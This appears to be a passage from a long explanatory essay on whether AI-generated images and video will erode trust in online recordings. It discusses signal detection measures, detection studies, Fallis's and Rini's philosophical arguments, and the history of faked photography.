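# Will people stop believing what they see online, and would that be bad?

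## What it means to believe an image online

AI models can now produce a realistic photograph or video from a written description. Many people expect this to make viewers lose trust in recordings (photographs, videos and audio files that a device made of a real event). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made that forecast in a 20-slide essay posted on 31 December 2025. He wrote that for most of his life he could safely assume that photographs and videos were largely accurate, but that this was no longer the case. He predicted that people would move "from assuming what we see is real by default, to starting with skepticism", and that the change would take years and feel uncomfortable. *What Is Instagram's Adam Mosseri Really Saying in His Year-End Memo?* (Malik, 2026) reprints the essay in full.

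Ian Goodfellow, who co-invented an early method of generating images, had made a similar prediction in 2017. He called it "a little bit of a fluke, historically" that people could rely on video to establish what had happened, according to The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust*. Mosseri offered no measurements to support his forecast. It deserves some weight because he runs Instagram, where such pictures circulate, but his position is also a reason for caution. Malik, a technology writer and investor, read the essay as a bid to have Instagram decide what is real. A week later, in *Who decides what's real in the age of AI?*, Malik reported Mosseri's reply that this was an overstatement and that proof of what a camera captured would have to come from the whole industry.

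Whether people will stop believing what they see online is a separate question from whether they would be worse off if they did. Mosseri confidently predicted that they will stop, but said little about whether that would be bad. People lose nothing when they stop believing fabricated videos, but they lose a good deal when they stop believing genuine footage of a flood or a police shooting. In either case, they could truthfully tell a pollster that they trust online video less than they used to.

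"Believing an image" can mean believing that a picture is a recording, or believing the claim attached to it. A reader of Malik's essay described how a New Zealand news site posted a story about homeless elderly people on Facebook, with a picture of an old couple in sleeping bags at a bus terminus. Some commenters declared the picture fake and concluded that the country had no such problem, although the article included statistics and quotes from officials. The reader did not say whether the picture was fake, but even a fake picture would not have shown that the article was wrong about homelessness.

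### Why people believe their eyes

Mosseri thought scepticism would be uncomfortable because people are born inclined to believe what they see, and he cited Malcolm Gladwell's book *Talking to Strangers* in support. Most of the research behind that idea is by Timothy Levine, who studies communication and deception at the University of Oklahoma. Levine calls this tendency the truth default, meaning that people accept what others tell or show them unless something triggers suspicion. In *When to believe lies*, he stresses that this acceptance is passive, and that most of the time people do not consider the question of honesty at all. He points out that his readers will not have wondered whether he really wrote the book he mentions until he raised the possibility.

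Believing by default saves effort. Levine argues that checking every incoming message would be an impossible burden, and that people who tried could neither learn from one another nor work together. Believing takes no extra step, whereas disbelief takes deliberate thought, according to Levine's *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical*. The default is also usually right, because most people are honest most of the time.

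How often people are right to believe a message depends partly on how many of the messages they see are honest. *Deception and Deception Detection* describes a simple model that Levine built with Hee Sun Park, in which a person's overall accuracy is their accuracy on truths times the share of messages that are true, plus their accuracy on lies times the share that are lies. Suppose a trusting person believes 90% of honest messages and catches only 30% of lies. If 95% of the messages they see are honest, they judge 87% correctly. If only half are honest, they judge 60% correctly, even though they are just as trusting as before. A large increase in fakes could therefore turn trust from a sensible habit into a bad one.

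Levine's theory is about people talking to each other. In *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Cavedon-Taylor argues that people also believe what they see in photographs spontaneously, and hold back only when they have a reason to, such as knowing that the outlet prints propaganda. The spread of deepfakes (generated or altered clips that realistically misrepresent a person or event) may now be such a reason.

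Some evidence suggests that the default of believing what we see is already weaker online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis covering more than 190,000 people, who more often rejected true information than accepted false information. That evidence concerns information in general more than images. Also, as in most experiments on fakes, participants were asked whether something was true or false. The question itself prompts suspicion, so the answers are a poor guide to what people take on trust while scrolling.

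### Discernment and response bias

Levine reports that people in lie-detection experiments are right about 54% of the time on average, and that they judge truths more accurately than lies. A single percentage like this combines discernment, which is how well a person tells real items from fakes, with response bias, which is a tendency to give one answer whatever the item. Scepticism, meaning a readiness to answer "fake", is a response bias, and a sceptical person may have good discernment or none.

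Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which began in research on perception. The theory assumes that each image gives the viewer some impression of how real it looks. Real images look more real on average, but some genuine photographs look odd and some fakes look fine. The viewer therefore has to set a threshold and accept whatever lies above it. This leads to two kinds of error: mistaken acceptance, which is believing that a fake is real, and mistaken rejection, which is believing that a real image is fake.

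The table shows three viewers who each look at 100 real images and 100 fakes. The numbers in the first two rows come from an example about remembering faces in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and the third row mirrors the first.

| Viewer | Real images accepted (hits) | Real images rejected (mistaken rejections) | Fakes accepted (mistaken acceptances) | Fakes rejected | Correct overall |
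|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 98 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 74% |
| Balanced | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 84% |
| Sceptical | 50 | 50 | 2 | 98 | 74% |

All three viewers have the same discernment and differ only in where they set the threshold for believing an image. The sceptical viewer catches 14 more fakes than the balanced one but also rejects 34 more real images. Because some fakes look as convincing as some real images, raising the threshold without improving discernment means rejecting more of both.

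The measure of discernment is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average impression that real images make and the average impression that fakes make, in standard deviations. The measure of response bias is the criterion, c, which is how far the viewer's threshold lies from the midpoint between those averages. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, give the formulas:

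d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real items the viewer accepts, and F is the share of fakes the viewer accepts. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. The balanced viewer therefore has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of 0. The other two also have a d′ of about 2, but c is about −1 for the trusting viewer and +1 for the sceptical one. A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell real items from fakes. Some researchers count a correctly spotted fake as the hit, which reverses the sign of c.

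A d′ of 2 would be very good for detecting generated video. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated. They found an average d′ of 0.66 and a criterion almost exactly at zero. By the formula, a viewer with that d′ would have to reject about 73% of real videos to catch nine fakes in ten.

Results are easy to misread without these two measures. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) tested 87 people on 18 real and 18 generated clips. Viewers accepted 64% of the real clips and about 43% of the generated ones as real, so they answered "real" slightly more than half the time. Yet the paper concluded that viewers had a general bias towards assuming that footage was synthetic. That bias did appear with real nature footage, where viewers judged more than half of the clips to be generated.

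### Three things that could happen

People who say that nobody will believe anything online any more could mean any of three outcomes, which would hurt different people.

Viewers could fall for more fakes as generators improve, because the fakes look more like recordings and d′ drops. Something like this is already happening. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (September 2026) published a test made of five-second silent clips of one person speaking, some real and the rest from seven recent video generators. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 76.0% of the real clips and caught 52.6% of the generated ones. On a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated faces, the same volunteers recognised about as many real clips (75.5%) but caught 74.5% of the fakes. By the formula above, d′ fell from about 1.3 on the 2025 collection to about 0.8 on the new test.

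The 52.6% catch rate is better than guessing, because the volunteers wrongly called only 24.0% of real clips fake. But they apparently did no better than guessing on clips that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, had made from the first frame of a real video. They caught 25.2% of those, about the rate to expect if the clips looked exactly like recordings. These were short clips without sound, and viewers did much better on two of the other generators, catching about three-quarters of their clips. Still, the best fakes of late 2026 can pass as real in that format, and anyone can download the model that made them.

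Alternatively, viewers could come to doubt everything. Their threshold for belief would rise and their discernment wouldn't change, so fakes would do less damage but real recordings would also be less convincing. Malik expects something close to this, writing that when people can't trust what they see, the simplest response is to tune it all out. The philosopher Taylor Matthews, whose work Cavedon-Taylor discusses, calls this habit cynicism and considers it an intellectual vice.

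Suspicion might even make people worse at judging what is true. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, defend their experiment, in which people primed to distrust a situation judged both lies and truths less accurately. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, finds their explanation implausible. He expects careful thought to help when a message contains something worth checking, but most of the dispute is about messages that don't.

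The third possibility is that viewers learn to trust selectively. Researchers call this calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the item or its source is. Viewers might develop it by learning to notice more in the image itself. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), researchers trained analysts on 50 generated images and 7 real ones. They chose real images with compression flaws and uneven focus so that the analysts would not treat every flaw as proof of AI. The analysts' ability to tell real images from generated ones (d′) rose by 0.36, while their small shift towards answering "AI" could have been due to chance. Viewers can also use information from outside the image, such as who posted it or its provenance (checkable information on where a file came from and how it was changed). Such information matters more as visible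 flaws disappear.

Mosseri's phrase about starting with scepticism could mean either general doubt or selective trust. He is plainly advising selective trust, since he wants viewers to ask who is sharing an image and why, and camera makers to cryptographically sign images as they are taken. It is unclear whether people will go to that trouble, because general doubt takes much less effort. Researchers can't distinguish the two with a survey that asks only how much people trust online images. Experiments can be ambiguous too. If a warning helps people catch more fakes, they may have become better at telling fakes from real images, or they may just be doubting every image more. Researchers can find out which only by looking at people's answers about real images.

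Opinions on where this leads fall roughly into three camps. The first expects epistemic collapse, in which people can no longer use recordings or reports to settle what happened. The commentator Nina Schick has warned of an "information apocalypse", and the philosophers Regina Rini and Don Fallis have given more careful reasons for worry. The second camp, which includes the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, thinks the fear is overblown. Some of its arguments rest on the idea that deepfakes may make themselves ineffective, since a fake video fools only people who still trust video. The third welcomes more doubt, because it thinks viewers trusted pictures too much to begin with. Mosseri is close to this view, since he called the new scepticism uncomfortable but never suggested resisting it.

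## How fakes reduce what a recording can tell a viewer

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry, including genuine ones. He thinks this is a problem even when nobody falls for the fakes.

People rely on video to learn about events they did not see. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), they trust it partly because faking a video used to take a lot of time and money, whereas anyone could draw a sketch or make a false statement. Fallis explains what viewers lose when faking a video becomes quick and cheap.

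### What it means for a video to carry information

Fallis takes his account of information from another philosopher, Brian Skyrms. On this account, a signal carries the information that an event happened if the signal is more likely when the event happened than when it did not. A wet pavement carries the information that it has rained, because pavements are wet more often after rain than in dry weather. It carries less information about rain on a street where people often wash their cars.

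Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, disagree with Fallis about how much harm deepfakes do, but they accept his measure and write it as a ratio:

P(video | event) ÷ P(video | no event)

How much a viewer can learn from a video of an event depends on the chance that such a video appears if the event happened, divided by the chance that one appears if it did not. If this ratio is 1, the viewer learns nothing from the video. Fakes lower the ratio because they make a video more likely to appear when the event did not happen.

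Fallis compares the effect of fakes to mimicry among snakes, a comparison Harris (2022) explains in *Real Fakes*. Coral snakes are venomous and have bright stripes that warn predators to keep away. Some harmless king snakes have similar stripes. Where both species live, a striped snake is less likely to be venomous, so a coral snake's stripes carry less information there, even though the coral snake itself is no different. An expert who can tell the two species apart still gets as much information from the stripes. Similarly, how much a viewer can learn from a video depends partly on how well they can recognise fakes.

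### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of bribery accusations against politicians are true. A video of the bribe appears for half of the true accusations, and a convincing fake appears for only 0.5% of the false ones, because fakes are hard to make. These figures are invented to illustrate the argument.

Out of 2,000 accusations, 200 are true and 100 of those come with a video. The other 1,800 are false and 9 of those come with a video. A viewer who sees a video should therefore be about 92% sure that the politician took the bribe, because 100 of the 109 videos are genuine. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

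(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92

If faking becomes easy and a convincing video appears for 10% of the false accusations, there are still 100 genuine videos, but there are now 180 fakes. The ratio has fallen from 100 to 5, and the viewer should be only about 36% sure. The genuine videos are the same as before, but each persuades a reasonable viewer much less.

The video is still evidence, since it raises the viewer's confidence from 10% to 36%. It would become worthless only if false accusations came with a video as often as true ones did. Fallis's argument therefore shows that fakes make recordings weaker evidence, which is a more modest conclusion than epistemic collapse.

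More cameras would not make up for the loss. Even if someone filmed every real bribe, the viewer would be only 53% sure, because the chance that a real bribe is filmed can at most double, from 50% to 100%, while the chance of a video appearing without a bribe has grown twentyfold. Videos from different witnesses would help more. Three independent videos, each with a ratio of 5, would make the viewer about 93% sure again. But someone who can generate one clip can easily generate three, so the viewer would also need a reason to think the witnesses were separate people.

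Viewers who can spot some fakes learn more from a video. If a viewer did as well with the bribery videos as the DF26 volunteers did with short clips, a video that looked real to them would leave them 47% sure instead of 36%. If all the fakes were as good as the LTX 2.3 clips in that test, the viewer's confidence would return to 36%. Fallis sees better detection as one way to restore the information in videos, but he later told Northeastern Global News that the tools for making and countering deepfakes were in an "arms race".

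### Which videos lose the most

The damage also depends on how likely the viewer thought the event was before seeing the video. The table changes only that likelihood and keeps the other figures from the bribery example.

| Viewer's confidence before the video | After the video, if fakes are rare (0.5%) | After the video, if fakes are common (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 36% |
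| 50% | 99% | 83% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 98% |

Fakes weaken a video as evidence most when it shows a surprising event, which is when people most need a recording to settle what happened. They hardly weaken videos of events that people already expected.

Surprising events are often the ones people have most reason to fake. Harris argues that the threat fakes pose to knowledge doesn't depend only on how many are already in circulation. He imagines that a politician's opponents plan to fake a video of the politician using a slur, then cancel the plan because a genuine video turns up. No fake exists, but anyone who believes the genuine video could easily have believed a fake one. Harris also rejects the view that a video loses its value as soon as someone could have faked it, because people have always been able to lie and we still learn things from each other.

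Harris concludes that what a recording can tell a viewer depends on how likely the environment is to contain convincing fakes on the relevant subject. This is a matter of people's motives as well as their abilities. Someone might well fake a video of a politician using a slur, but hardly anyone would bother to fake one of the same politician voicing a platitude. A video of a friend's birthday party is usually trustworthy for the same reason, unless the friend knows skilled pranksters. Harris also points out that most deepfakes at the time were pornographic, and he doubts that they made footage of political speeches any less trustworthy.

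How much information online video has lost depends on what it shows. Video of a politician disgracing themselves just before an election may have lost most of its value as evidence, while video of a hotel room has lost little. Easy video generation weakens the protection that Harris describes, though, because people need much less motive to type a sentence than to spend a week editing.

### False beliefs, missed truths and weaker reasons

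Fallis thinks this loss of information harms viewers in three ways. Viewers who do not notice a fake come to believe something false. Viewers who know about fakes may refuse to believe a genuine video, and so fail to learn something true. And viewers who believe a genuine video have weaker justification than they once had. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, and Cavedon-Taylor also discuss these three harms.

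In the bribery example, a viewer who believed every video used to get 9 false beliefs along with 100 true ones. Once fakes are common, the same viewer gets 180 false beliefs along with the 100 true ones. A viewer who believes none avoids the false beliefs but misses the true ones. A perfectly reasonable viewer would think each accusation 36% likely and make neither mistake, but would still not know which politicians had taken bribes. Viewers need better discernment or information from outside the video to recover what they have lost.

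Harris notes that people may give up on a question because checking whether a recording is real would take too long, even if they are confident that they could eventually tell. Someone who reacts to fakes by avoiding the news will also learn less. An experiment that counts only how many fakes people believe would not measure these losses.

### Fake barns and altered scans

Weaker justification is the least obvious of the three harms, because the viewer has watched a genuine video and believes something true. But Matthews and Kidd quote Fallis as saying that such a belief "probably does not qualify as knowledge". Taylor Matthews has developed this suggestion using a well-known puzzle about barns.

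Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* (2021) describes a train passenger, Barnaby, who admires a barn. He does not know that the local council has filled the area with fake barn fronts to attract tourists, but he happens to be looking at a real barn. Most philosophers who study knowledge say that Barnaby does not know he is looking at a barn, because he could easily have looked at a fake and believed the same thing. They call a belief "safe" if it could not easily have been false, so Barnaby's belief is unsafe.

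In *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (2023), Matthews applies the puzzle to a radiologist called Derek, who is checking a batch of lung scans for cancer. A hacker has added fake tumours to all the scans except one. Derek happens to pick the unaltered scan and correctly concludes that the patient has no tumour. Matthews argues that Derek doesn't know this, because he could easily have picked another scan and reached a false conclusion.

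Matthews based the case on a real experiment from 2019, in which researchers in Israel added fake tumours to CT scans and showed the scans to three radiologists. According to Matthews, the radiologists missed the fakes 90% of the time. After the researchers told them about the fakes, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the altered scans. Three people are a very small sample, but the result shows that training in reading scans does not guarantee skill at noticing altered ones.

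Derek's case differs from Barnaby's because a hacker who only adds tumours cannot make a diseased lung look healthy. If Derek had picked another scan, he would have wrongly concluded that the patient had cancer, whereas Barnaby, looking elsewhere, would have wrongly concluded that he was looking at a barn. On Skyrms's measure, a scan that looks clean carries about as much information as before the attack, and only the scans that show tumours carry less. Derek's way of reading scans has become unreliable overall, but his belief that this patient has no cancer is in little danger of being false. The example would be stronger if the hacker had erased tumours instead.

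Matthews and Kidd offer another case that avoids this problem. A hacker adds a fake tumour to the scan of a patient who happens to have cancer, and the radiologist concludes from the scan that the patient has cancer. The radiologist is right only by luck, since the scan would have looked the same if the patient had been healthy. A viewer who watches a fake video of a politician taking a bribe that the politician did in fact take is in the same position.

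Matthews then asks what happens if the hacker alters just one scan in Derek's batch. The answer depends on how much risk of error is compatible with knowledge. Duncan Pritchard, whose theory Matthews examines, holds that people lack knowledge if they could easily have formed a false belief in the same way. By "easily" he means that a small difference in the world would have led to the error, even if the error was improbable. A lottery win is improbable, but only a few balls would have to fall differently for a losing ticket to win. Pritchard can therefore say that ticket holders who believe they have lost only because the odds are against them do not know it. Matthews argues that, by the same standard, one altered scan is enough to deprive Derek of knowledge. He adds that an internet of mostly genuine videos with a few excellent fakes closely resembles that batch of scans, so Pritchard would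 have to accept that people gain no knowledge from online videos.

John Greco's more forgiving theory requires that people's beliefs almost always be true in their environment. Derek therefore lacks knowledge if the hacker has altered nearly every scan, but not if the hacker has altered only one. This seems the better standard for video, because people learn from what others tell them even though some people lie, and it would be odd to hold video to a stricter rule. It also fits Fallis's argument that fakes do more damage as their number grows. In the bribery example, 100 out of 109 videos might just count as "almost always", but 100 out of 280 clearly would not.

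Some of the disagreement is about what "knowledge" means. Cardiff University notes that, in studies, people without philosophical training have been more willing than philosophers to say that someone like Barnaby knows he is seeing a barn. Matthews hopes his cases will be more convincing than the barn example because deepfake technology exists. In 2023 he still thought people were unlikely to encounter a sophisticated deepfake. That is harder to assume now that anyone can download a model that makes short clips that pass as real, although the chance still depends heavily on the subject and where people look.

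### The reply from animal mimicry

Atencia-Linares and Artiga agree with Fallis that deepfakes reduce the information in photographs and videos. But they doubt the loss will be serious, because animals have long copied each other's signals without making them useless.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga reply in part that mimics depend on the animals they copy. If harmless striped snakes became too common, predators would learn to ignore the stripes, which would then protect neither the harmless snakes nor the dangerous ones they copy. Deepfakes similarly work only because people trust videos. If fakes became so common that viewers ignored all videos, the fakes would have no effect either, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga expect the fakes would then disappear. They think a stable balance between honest and fake images is more likely, since honest and fake signals usually reach one in nature.

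They also describe four things that keep signals honest: cost, physical limits, punishment and shared interest. Cheap generation affects each of these differently.

A signal is more reliable when it is harder to fake than to send honestly. Some animals use the same pigments for bright colouring and for their immune systems, so a sickly animal cannot spare the pigment to look healthy. In 2022, Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, a lot of time and plenty of good footage, whereas a child could take an honest photograph with a phone. For many subjects, faking a recording is now easier than making a real one. Anyone can generate a video of a flood by describing it, but to film a real flood, someone has to be there when it happens.

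Physical limits can make a signal hard to fake. Funnel-web spiders compete for webs by shaking them, and a light spider can't shake a web the way a heavy one can. A camera has a similar limit, because it automatically records what is in front of it. Polaroids were particularly hard to doctor. But someone scrolling through a feed sees only a picture and may be unable to tell whether a camera made it. The camera's limits help that viewer only if something such as provenance data shows that the picture came from a camera.

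Newspapers and scientific journals punish people who manipulate images, much as rhesus monkeys that find food and fail to call the others can be harassed. Punishment is still a good deterrent for people who have a career to lose, but a poor one for someone with an anonymous account, who can open another.

Shared interest is the reason for honesty that depends least on technology. Hungry chicks beg honestly because they and their parents both want the chicks to eat when they need to. Parents who send photographs to a grandmother want her to see what the children really look like, and she wants that too. Atencia-Linares and Artiga also mention Airbnb and eBay, but those are weaker examples, since someone selling a damaged sofa has a reason to hide the damage. In an election campaign, the person posting a video and the person watching it may have no shared interest.

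The paper is optimistic, but it accepts that photographs could lose their value as signals if honest and dishonest ones became equally easy to make, though in 2022 it saw no sign of a serious threat. It also argues that it could make sense to keep trusting videos even if most were fake, provided that the fakes were harmless clips of funny cats. Viewers would then lose little by being wrong, but a video would still be weaker evidence that the event it showed had happened.

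### When a failed fake costs nothing

The argument that fakes limit themselves is also weaker when fakes are quick and easy to generate. Harmless snakes with bright stripes are easy to see, so if predators stop avoiding the stripes, the snakes get eaten and their numbers fall. But someone who posts a fake that nobody believes may lose only a few minutes.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a fake costs c to make, including any punishment the maker expects, and is worth g to the maker if the viewer believes it. If the chance that the viewer believes it is p, making the fake is worthwhile as long as

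p × g > c

If a fake costs $1,000 to make and is worth $10,000 to its maker when believed, it is worth making only if the chance of belief is at least 10%. If it costs $1, that threshold drops to 1 in 10,000. As Atencia-Linares and Artiga say, viewers' distrust eventually discourages people from making fakes, but when fakes are nearly free, this happens only after viewers have stopped believing almost all videos of that kind, including the genuine ones. The balance between fakes and genuine recordings may therefore be stable even when viewers can learn very little from a recording.

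Some makers do not need anyone to believe them. Harris notes that some people have published fake news simply to attract visitors and earn money from advertising. A viewer who watches a strange video, decides that it is fake and shares it as a joke has still given its maker attention. If a is the value of that attention, the condition becomes

a + p × g > c

When a is greater than c, the fake is worth making even if p is zero. So distrust alone would not stop people from making fakes. They would stop only if viewers also stopped watching, or if platforms stopped rewarding the people who make them.

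Other makers of fakes want to confuse people. Harris describes a propaganda method, usually associated with Russia, that spreads many incompatible stories so that people hesitate to believe anything. The method succeeds when a viewer ignores a genuine recording. A politician who wants to deny a genuine recording may benefit from the same confusion. The comparison with snakes doesn't fit this kind of propaganda, because a harmless snake gains nothing when predators stop taking coral snakes seriously.

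For a related reason, Cavedon-Taylor doubts that deepfakes will bring about their own end. In the early days of the internet, he says, someone could have predicted that trolling would be short-lived, because it relied on trolls being rare and on most people taking online conversation seriously. He doubts that either was still true by 2024, yet trolling had grown to include publishing people's private details and sending armed police to their homes on false pretences. This is good evidence that a nuisance can survive becoming familiar, but weaker evidence about fakes meant to deceive, because trolls can succeed without being believed.

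The mimicry argument still holds for makers who need people to believe them and have something to lose. A newspaper that publishes a fake video risks its reputation, so c is high for the newspaper even if the video cost little to make. Videos from such sources can still carry a lot of information even when similar videos from strangers carry almost none.

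## Whether trust rests on the image or on who shows it

A newspaper's reputation can make up for some of a video's lost credibility, but only if viewers can reasonably trust a recording because of who shows it. Regina Rini thinks recordings have mattered so much because they let viewers see what happened without taking anyone's word for it. Joshua Habgood-Coote replies that viewers were relying on other people all along. If Rini is right, convincing fakes destroy a kind of evidence that reputation can't replace, whereas on Habgood-Coote's view they damage a system of trust that people have repaired before.

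### Recordings as a check on what people say

Most of what people know about public events comes from what others tell them, which is called testimony. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Rini explains why believing testimony is usually reasonable. Someone who reports an event implies that they are sincere and know what they are talking about, and anyone who keeps spreading falsehoods gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot. Rini argues that recordings strengthen this incentive to be honest and accurate. She calls them an "epistemic backstop", a check that catches lies and errors in testimony.

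Sometimes a recording corrects false testimony. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. In 1974, he handed over a tape from his own secret recording system that recorded him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018, a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. Fukuda denied it, and she released a recording from her phone. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body, but he soon had to resign.

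Rini thinks recordings do more good by discouraging lies beforehand. People who know someone may be filming have a reason to tell the truth, even if they are not especially honest. She gives the example of Donald Trump, who fired the FBI director James Comey and then tweeted in May 2017 that Comey had "better hope" there were no tapes of their conversations. A month later Trump admitted he had none. Rini believes the threat backfired because it reminded people that Comey, who surely knew about Nixon's tapes, had a strong reason to describe the conversations accurately.

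This deterrent depends on the chance that someone recorded the event, multiplied by the chance that people will believe the recording. Phones have made recording more likely, but fakes make people less likely to believe what was recorded. Rini limits her claim to public events, since most people don't expect to be recorded at home. She suspects that people lie much less than they did before recording became widespread, but offers no measurements.

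Rini expects the damage to come through "backstop crises", public rows over whether a recording is real. She imagines a politician who says something offensive on a video call to a news programme. The politician's staff claim that an impostor was using the politician's face and voice. Experts argue for weeks about the movement of a lip, and most viewers side with their party. Whoever is right, everyone has seen that people can reasonably dispute a recording. After enough of these rows, people speaking about public events would have little reason to fear that a recording might contradict them. Rini describes these predictions as speculative. In 2020 she was looking five or ten years ahead, so the period she had in mind has only recently begun.

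People managed without recordings for most of history. The earliest known sound recording dates from 1857 and the oldest surviving film from 1888. Rini accepts that older habits of judging testimony might be good enough, but she doubts that people can return to them. Nobody alive in a wealthy country grew up without recordings, so nobody there has a lifetime's practice at settling disputes without them. People might become too credulous, or paranoid. She also worries that habits suited to eyewitnesses and newspapers won't work when a claim can cross the world instantly. Some of her critics say people should never have trusted recordings so much. Rini thinks the trust was reasonable, and that losing it suddenly would be harmful even if it was misplaced.

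### Relying on the people behind the camera

Rini's argument depends on a difference between photographs and paintings. In Berlin she saw an 1857 painting of a ruined temple at Agrigento in Sicily, which she had visited, and felt that something was wrong with it. She learned from a photograph that the view was impossible, because the painter had rearranged the scene to improve the composition. Someone who looks at a painting depends on the painter's skill and honesty, much as a listener depends on a speaker's, but a camera records things that the photographer never noticed. Following Cavedon-Taylor, Rini therefore treats learning from a photograph as closer to seeing something than to being told about it.

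She fears that fakes will reduce recordings to the level of paintings. Fallis similarly told Axios in 2019 that photographs and videos would become "no more probative, than a drawing". A recording would then be just one more person's word, so it could not settle a dispute about whom to believe.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that Rini has left out a possibility. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on people they have never met to have designed, made and maintained it properly, rather than taking a particular person's word for the temperature or relying only on their own eyes. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg developed this account of instruments, and Habgood-Coote extends it to cameras. On his view, people who learn something from a video depend on a whole group of others to follow the norms for filming, editing and showing videos.

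Until the 1980s, for example, manufacturers and printers set up colour film and its processing to reproduce white skin accurately, so photographs often hid dark-skinned people's faces in shadow. These pictures were inaccurate, though nobody had doctored them, because of choices made by people most viewers never thought about.

If Habgood-Coote is right, a deceptive deepfake breaks norms that people already break in other ways, such as by changing a clip's speed or giving it a false caption. It makes recordings less reliable without changing the kind of trust viewers place in them. This fits Fallis's measure, on which videos lose information by degrees. Habgood-Coote also doubts that a check on testimony has to be independent of all testimony. People might instead compare reports with one another, without treating any of them as the foundation for the rest.

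Rini's own examples partly support him. She imagines Nixon blaming voice-faking software for the Watergate tape. That would be a weak excuse even now, because listeners had good reason to trust a tape that came from Nixon's own recording system and that he handed over himself.

Fukuda's case fits Rini's account better. The recording came from his accuser, so someone who already doubted her had little reason to trust it, except that faking his voice would have been difficult. An official in his position today could more plausibly call the recording a fake. Recordings whose source is unknown or is a party to the dispute could therefore lose the most credibility.

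### How people dealt with earlier fakes

Habgood-Coote also argues that people have manipulated photographs since the 1840s, so if widespread fakes destroyed trust in recordings, they should have done so already.

In the 1860s, the American photographer William Mumler sold portraits in which a ghostly figure appeared with the sitter. Some customers recognised the ghosts as living people. According to Artnet News, a doctor who sat for Mumler in 1863 saw that the spirit in his picture was his wife, who was still alive. Prosecutors in New York brought a fraud case in 1869, and the American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler* describes a preliminary hearing with seven days of testimony and argument. Photographers identified nine ways to produce a ghost, including double exposure. One of these photographers submitted a picture he had made of the showman P. T. Barnum with the ghost of Abraham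 Lincoln, according to a 2013 article by Kate Scott.

The prosecution could not prove how Mumler had made his own pictures, and the case failed. Afterwards the *New York World* asked who could still trust a photograph, and predicted ruined reputations and confused historians. Mumler's career declined, but other photographers in France and Britain took up the trade. Showing how the trick could work had damaged Mumler's business but had not created a norm that others followed.

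Eugène Appert, a Paris portrait photographer, faked photographs for a political purpose. In 1871, after French troops had crushed the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government, he issued nine pictures called *Crimes of the Commune*. The Metropolitan Museum of Art explains that he hired actors to restage each scene in his studio, pasted their pictures onto backgrounds, and put the heads of real Commune figures on their bodies. He labelled the pictures with dates and names, and one caption gives the time of a massacre as half past four. Habgood-Coote thinks that many French viewers probably believed the pictures, though this is uncertain. In the 1930s a historian still took them for unaltered photographs of staged scenes.

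The French government later banned Appert's faked series for "disturbing the public peace", a charge that did not require proof that the pictures were false. It treated other photographs of the Commune the same way. Censors accepted pictures of ruined buildings but looked closely at portraits of people, according to Hyperallergic's *The Father of French Journalism Who Documented Paris's Socialist Revolution*.

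Habgood-Coote's best evidence comes from American newspapers. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) suggests that the illustrated newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s are perhaps the closest thing in history to a world full of deepfakes. Until the 1880s, newspapers could not print photographs, so engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them. When a new process let newspapers print photographs directly, their staff kept altering them. The engraver Stephen Horgan wrote in 1884 that newspapers changed every photograph to some degree before printing it.

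People in the trade defended the practice openly. The historian Andie Tucher (2017) explains in *I believe in faking* that "fake" then usually meant a modest embellishment or correction that made a story or picture more vivid. Her title comes from a speech that a photographer gave to the Photographers' Association of America in 1902.

The word had already begun to turn into an insult. By the late 1890s, journalists who wanted recognition as professionals were publicly committing themselves to facts. News photographers then did the same, and called colleagues "fakers" if they manipulated their pictures. Tucher shows that this argument helped establish photojournalism as a profession. Some newspapers ignored the new norm, such as the *New York Evening Graphic*, which in the 1920s illustrated scandals with "composographs", collages of staged scenes and stock photographs. By then, other journalists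 thought such pictures broke the rules.

This history shows that people can come to trust a press that was once full of altered photographs. It is less clear how readers coped in the meantime, because Habgood-Coote has no measurements of what they believed in the 1880s and 1890s. Many of the alterations were small, whereas a deepfake can invent an entire event. The debate that Tucher describes lasted from about 1885 to 1910, so viewers today could face decades of unreliable recordings before a similar recovery.

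### What a reliable outlet adds

In *Video on demand* (2021), Keith Raymond Harris argues that viewers already have a way to cope with fakes, because a video's power as evidence comes from its source as well as its content. As Cavedon-Taylor summarises the argument, fakes may threaten "bare" footage, but footage that an appropriate source presents should lose little of its value.

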